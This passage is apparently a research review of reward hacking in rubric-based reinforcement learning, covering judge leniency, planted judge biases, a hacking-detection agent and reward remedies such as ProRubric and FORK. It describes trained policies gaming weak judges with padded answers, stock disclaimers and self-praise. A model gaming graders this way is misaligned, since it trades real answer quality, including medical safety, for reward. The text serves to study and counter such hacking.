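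*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether judges give credit only when the required content is present. It took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. These rates are too high if GPT-5.5 missed some of the relevant content, but a careful judge's rate should have been close to zero.

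In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only noted that guidelines differ between regions. It did not ask where the patient lives or give a schedule, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these two judges. In both runs, including the one with the newer small judge, the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. This is worse than the plateau that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

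### A warning sign that needs no judge

Sending every checkpoint to three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which they calculate from the policy's own probabilities.

They first show the policy the rubric along with the prompt and have it write ten answers. Then they measure how likely the same policy is to write those answers with the rubric in view, and how likely without it:

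Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_cond)

Here ℓ_prompt is the average log-probability per token when the policy is given only the prompt, and ℓ_cond is the same average when it is also given the rubric. Δ is normally negative, because the answers are less likely without the rubric. The closer Δ gets to zero, the more the policy answers as if it had been given the rubric.

The method works because the policy can satisfy much of a rubric when it is allowed to read it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when it saw the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. No checkpoint from the weak-judge run came close to 0.75 without the rubric. Training on rubrics can thus be seen as teaching a model to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it can already write with it.

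In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, though the benefit was modest. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

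The gap also doesn't show whether the rubric is good. It measures how closely the policy's answers resemble those it writes when shown the rubric, so it will still look good if the rubric leads to poor answers.

### When the rubric itself is the problem

To test for this, the three reference judges in the audit chose between answers from the base model and the trained policy, first using the rubric and then without seeing it, which is called rubric-free judging.

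The verdicts were close to opposite. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, the same three models preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, both on the medical test prompts and on HealthBench conversations:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
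|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The overall rating fell less with a stronger training judge, but it still fell. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. *Rubric Dropout* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both from 2026, found similar declines.

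The instructions for rubric-free judging may explain part of the medical result. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it counts against the long answers that rubric training produces. On HealthBench, where answer length changed less, the judges were much more evenly divided and preferred the base model on about 57% of the prompts with a clear winner.

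Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for presence, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria for absence, which check for errors or things an answer should leave out. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or ramble, which may be why the synthetic pitfalls in RaR had no effect.

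The trained policy improved on the presence criteria, which carried most of the weight. It met 42.5% of them by weight, up from 27.6%, while its result on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a model can achieve by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This link between the rubrics' imbalance and the worse answers is only correlational, since nobody trained a policy on more balanced rubrics for comparison. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.008), so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

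HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of their weight on presence, but that doesn't explain why the policy's ratings declined less there. The policy was the same one, trained on the same unbalanced rubrics, and the rubric-free judges never saw HealthBench's criteria. Something else about the HealthBench conversations must explain the smaller decline.

Longer answers also score higher on HealthBench, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduced a correction that deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Of the five OpenAI models it lists, GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the correction (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9). Other developers have started to use the correction, and in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) it put the new model behind two proprietary models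 on the harder version of the benchmark.

The same correction would remove most of the HealthBench gain in the audit. The policy trained with the strong judge gained 9.6 points, but its answers grew by about 1,400 characters, for which the correction would subtract about 8 points. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI calibrated the correction on its own models, but it shows that length could account for much of a rubric gain.

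This audit can't establish that patients or doctors would prefer the base model's answers, because no people compared them. The reference judges are language models and may share some of the training judge's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

### Planting a bias in the judge

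In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's weaknesses the policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a weakness themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

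A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features are particular words, a warm or well-wishing tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers record the two parts of the reward separately, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus. They date the start of hacking to when the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature is common among high-scoring answers.

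They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
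| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If a share p of good answers and a share q of the others have the feature, the ratio is

OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. If 30% of good answers and 45% of the others contained self-praise, the value would be about 0.53.

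Policies learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature was more common in good answers. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so if good medical answers often end with a kind word, training on medical quality makes kind words more common too, and the policy earns the bonus more often. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. This explanation is plausible, and the pattern also held with smaller and larger bonuses, but it rests on six combinations. How common a feature was at the start probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two remaining settings showed no hacking because the features were too rare.

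Once hacking started, it spread faster for features the model could produce more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features, and the format bias spread much more slowly.

Biases that took longer to find were not less harmful. On HealthBench, the base model scored 42.8 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1, well below the base model, while those trained with the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2. Such damage does not always show up on general chat benchmarks. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias, the policy dropped from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, but its Arena-Hard score of 10.5 was about the same as the base model's 10.3.

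CHERRL can also be used to test detectors because the start of hacking is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards in the training logs. It compares early and late answers, identifies a feature the policy may be exploiting, and measures how common that feature is at different steps to narrow down when it began to rise sharply. The best version found the hacking in all six runs for about five cents per run. Its estimate of when hacking started was off by 4 to 16 steps in five runs and by 82 in the format run, where hacking set in gradually. Simpler monitors that examined the policy's reasoning at fixed steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

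All six runs contained hacking, so the test measures how well the agent dates the hacking, but not how often it would report hacking in a run that had none. The planted biases were also mostly stylistic and left obvious traces in the text. The agent has not been tested on a run where the main problem is answers that meet only half of a compound criterion, which leave no such traces.

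## Experiments that change the reward to reduce reward hacking

Researchers have proposed several remedies for reward hacking, each based on a different suspected cause: missing criteria, fixed criteria, combining scores in a weighted sum, or no penalty for needless content. Testing a remedy therefore also helps test whether the suspected cause is right.

### Adding and refining criteria

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will try. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and writes new criteria for differences that the rubric misses. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from a control model, which is either the starting model or the policy one step earlier.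 For example, if two answers describe the same test for carbon dioxide but one adds an irrelevant remark, the original rubric may give both full marks, while a new criterion can give them different scores.

Starting from human-written rubrics, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval to 55.0%, compared with 46.4% when the rubrics stayed fixed. Correcting for length reduced the lead to 2.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the lead was 1.9 points, or about four of the 198 questions.

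Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the mistakes that matter most are those among the best answers. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀ has a known ideal solution:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty. The reward is in an exponent, so high-scoring answers dominate. With β = 0.2, training weights an answer that scores 1 about 148 times as heavily as one that scores 0. Training therefore goes badly wrong when the rubric can't distinguish excellent answers from good ones, while errors in scoring poor answers do little harm.

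One method scores answers from strong models with the current rubric, takes the top two, and has GPT-4.1 write a criterion that separates them. In one medical example, the new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After four rounds with a varied pool of answers, the trained policy won 34.4% of medical comparisons with Qwen3-8B, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. GPT-4.1 deliberately served as both rubric writer and judge to keep the standard constant, so it is unclear whether other judges would agree. With longer training, the win rate still declined, but later than with the initial rubrics, so better criteria delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

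### Ignoring some criteria at each step

When a criterion earns the same reward at every training step, the policy can find an easy way to satisfy it, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, and each later step reinforces that shortcut. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores a random part of each rubric, usually 30% or 50% of its criteria, and draws a new selection at every step.

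All answers to a prompt must be scored on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group. Suppose two identical answers meet criterion A but not criterion B. If the first were scored only on A and the second only on B, they would score 1 and 0, and training would encourage the first and discourage the second.

Averaged over many selections, dropout changes only the scale of an answer's lead over its group, which GRPO removes when it standardizes the rewards. What remains is noise. Before standardization, the variance it adds to the lead is

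Var = f(1 − f) · Σ d_k²

where f is the share of criteria ignored and d_k is the part of the lead that comes from criterion k. If an answer leads by 6 points on one criterion, the sum is 36. If it leads by 1 point on each of six criteria, the sum is 6. Dropout thus blurs the signal most for answers that owe their lead to a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. It also suggests a limit: a padded answer that touches on everything in the rubric leads on many criteria at once, so dropout should barely disturb it.

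GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge, used every 20 steps. Without dropout, Qwen3-8B's reference score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The science results come from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

| Qwen3-8B, reference score | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
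|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores but slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given 31.2 and 67.5, higher than the dropout scores late in training. Picking the best of about 30 noisy checkpoints slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, but is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap between the two methods in science. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop, but occasional checks with a reference judge, or the self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, could provide that information.

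The gains are also uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. Qwen3-4B in medicine had two runs with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 without dropout.

Random selection works less well when criteria repeat each other, as they often do. One rubric, for a question about the usual age for a childhood elbow injury, has three criteria on the same anatomical explanation and a fourth that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If three criteria make the same demand, 50% dropout removes all three only about one time in eight. A variant that drops similar criteria together removes all three half the time, and it raised late reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain disappears in a comparison with the better of the two 4B runs.

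All these scores, including the reference judge's, are based on rubrics. They show that dropout reduces undeserved credit, but they can't measure harm that the rubrics don't cover.

### Letting easy criteria make up for vital ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes reward hacking to the way the reward combines the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the vital point can make up the lost score on other criteria. Recognizing an emergency may add no more to the score than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce.

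To look for this harm, the researchers scored medical answers for coverage and appropriateness. They measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. For appropriateness, they used a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. Its agreement with physicians on the appropriateness criteria (0.62) was close to the average physician's (0.65).

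Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote a 10,900-character reply when given only the message "My baby has a fever", and the reply failed both physician criteria for the case.

The incentive to hack the reward was visible before any training. The researchers edited the base model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescored them on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 22.7 points.

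Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it:

R = (Σ W_g s_g) / (Σ W_g)

W_g is the total weight of the criteria in group g, and s_g is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. In a plain sum of three criteria with weight 1 each, meeting one of them always adds 1. If the three form a group, meeting one adds 3 if the answer also meets the other two and nothing if it doesn't, so an answer that meets only the easy criteria gets no credit for them.

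A model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

| Training of Qwen3-4B in medicine | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
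| Weighted sum, vital criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, one general criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

### What the controls rule out

Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42% and barely changed their appropriateness. They were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so length may be part of the problem. But ProRubric's answers were even longer, at 9,800 characters against 6,800, and did better.

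A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, restored most of the appropriateness but lost two thirds of the gain in coverage. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained models in nearly the same order. However, Doubao-mini supplied the rewards throughout training, so its errors may still contribute to the damage.

Supervised fine-tuning is the control that most weakens the case for rubric rewards. The researchers trained the same model on sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the base model, and HealthBench coverage was level with ProRubric's. Rubrics seem safer for choosing examples to imitate than as a target to optimize. However, the fine-tuned model's scores fell from 65.2 to 59.5 on medical exam questions and from 41.1 to 36.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

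The table supports the claim that summing separate verdicts does harm, but it gives less support to ProRubric's design. Asking for one score for the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric in medicine, and slightly better with the 8B model. This is the implicit aggregation that had already worked better in RaR. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

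Adding one general criterion to the ordinary rubric also helped, recovering 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria. The criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Because this is close to what the physician criteria test, the researchers don't count it as part of their method. Combining it with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1.

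That is still well below the base model's 54.1. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the sum across groups, which still rewards a longer answer for satisfying more groups.

The results were worst in medicine. For each domain, two judges who saw no rubric compared the base model with the policy after ordinary rubric training. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the base model won, followed by the change in a general appropriateness score based on four criteria, such as relevance to the user's situation.

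| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers base | GPT-5.6-luna prefers base | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The judges seem to disagree about the science answers because they value completeness differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers overall, but when asked only about repetition and needless material, it marked nearly all of them as failing. Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse, since both judges strongly preferred the trained policy in the writing domain, though the paper doesn't establish why.

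Across seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 39.2, supervised fine-tuning 45.0, ordinary rubric training 45.6 and ProRubric 46.9. ProRubric's lead over ordinary rubric training is small, at 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is slightly unequal because one fine-tuned model handled every domain, while the rubric methods trained a separate policy for each.

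### Grouping the bicarbonate rubric

Grouping can fix some problems with the sodium bicarbonate rubric but not others. Its items could be split into two groups. One contains the recommended dose, the reason for a partial correction and the risk of overcorrection, with a total weight of 2.6. The other contains the four items about the calculation and the patient's values, with a total weight of 2.7.

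The short, safe answer meets every item in the safety group and keeps its score of 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. The detailed, unsafe answer gets nothing for safety. A strict judge also rejects one of its calculation items because the answer never notes the lower dose. The whole calculation group then fails, and the score drops from 0.38 to 0. A lenient judge accepts that item, so the group is complete and the unsafe answer keeps 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, which is still higher than the safe answer's score.

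Grouping thus gives a correct verdict more weight but doesn't fix a wrong one. A failure clause could fix it by withholding credit for the calculation from any answer that recommends the full 780 mEq in four hours, but someone would have to think of the clause and the judge would have to apply it correctly. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for such gaps in rubrics before training. One model writes answers that pass every criterion but fail the task, and another revises the rubric until those answers no longer pass.

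### Making needless sentences costly

A rubric mostly measures recall, which is whether an answer contains what it should. It leaves out precision, the share of the answer's content that belongs there. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward called FORK that also measures precision.

The grader first splits an answer into units of about one sentence and matches them to the criteria they help to satisfy. Each criterion has one point of credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The grader also checks whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, recall R is the usual rubric coverage, and the reward combines them:

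F_β = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β favors recall. At β = 1, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. A simple average would give both answers 0.5, so a policy could make up for poor precision with higher recall.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts from RubricHub, a large set of synthetic rubrics. GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubrics, compared the trained models' answers with the base model's.

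| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate, RubricHub-Medical | Win rate, HealthBench | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on criteria for absence | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two universal criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
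| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

On RubricHub-Medical, FORK won 68.0% of comparisons with the base model, while OnlineRubrics, the best of the coverage rewards, won 10.6%. On HealthBench, FORK won 74.1% and OnlineRubrics 22.1%. The paper's abstract attributes the OnlineRubrics figures to the original rubric reward, which did worse.

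In one example, a policy trained with the ordinary coverage reward gave a reasonable answer to a question about a cough, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then answered the question again several times. This reward does not penalize such repetition.

The universal criteria covered the two properties FORK measures, necessity and factual correctness, but were added to the sum as just two more yes/no items. They barely helped on RubricHub-Medical. The general criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had a larger effect, perhaps because it carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, between a sixth and a third of the total.

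Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics reward responses too heavily for what they contain. Giving more weight to criteria that require something to be absent partly tests this idea, and it had little effect. That result doesn't refute the suspicion, because extra weight can't penalize mistakes that no criterion covers.

With the overall-preference reward, the grader decides whether the new answer is better than the base model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. Training with this reward came close to FORK's win rates, though with less coverage, which makes it harder to credit FORK's specific design for the result. FORK's grader also agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences are necessary (a correlation of 0.53). The essential step may be to penalize needless content, whatever the formula.

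GPT-5.4 used the same instructions as in Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, which favor short, accurate answers. With a different set of instructions, FORK still beat the base model in 84.8% and 88.6% of comparisons. In separate ratings, FORK's answers were more complete than the base model's, about as accurate, and less concise.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Three of these papers tried changing the criteria's weights, and none found much benefit. Tripling the weight of vital criteria did not change appropriateness, and adding weight to criteria that require something to be absent had mixed effects. In the dropout experiments, a method that emphasizes the criteria on which answers differ most finished at 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The weights seem to matter less than the fact that extra material can raise the score and almost never lowers it.

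The papers differ on whether to limit the weighted sum. FORK keeps it as the measure of coverage and still produces answers that judges prefer to the base model's. ProRubric limits it but has no general penalty for needless content, and its answers remain below the base model's in appropriateness. This suggests that the weighted sum is harmful mainly when nothing counteracts it. However, no experiment has compared the two methods directly, and Ryu and colleagues did not test FORK on the physician criteria where ProRubric fell short.

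They also suggest different times to stop training. According to the reference judge in the dropout experiment, ordinary medical training seemed to help for 240 steps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a repeat of the ordinary run fell from 55.8 to 35.9 on the physician criteria in the first 50 steps. The two experiments used different models and judges, and they also measured different kinds of harm. A developer who tracks a stronger judge's rubric score can stop before undeserved credit outweighs real improvement, but the answers may already be much less appropriate by then.

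The medical evidence for dropout, ProRubric and FORK all comes from RubricHub, so some of their shared findings may reflect a flaw in that dataset. The trained models were also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model might satisfy the vital criteria more easily and rely less on easy ones, or it might be better at finding whatever the new reward fails to penalize.
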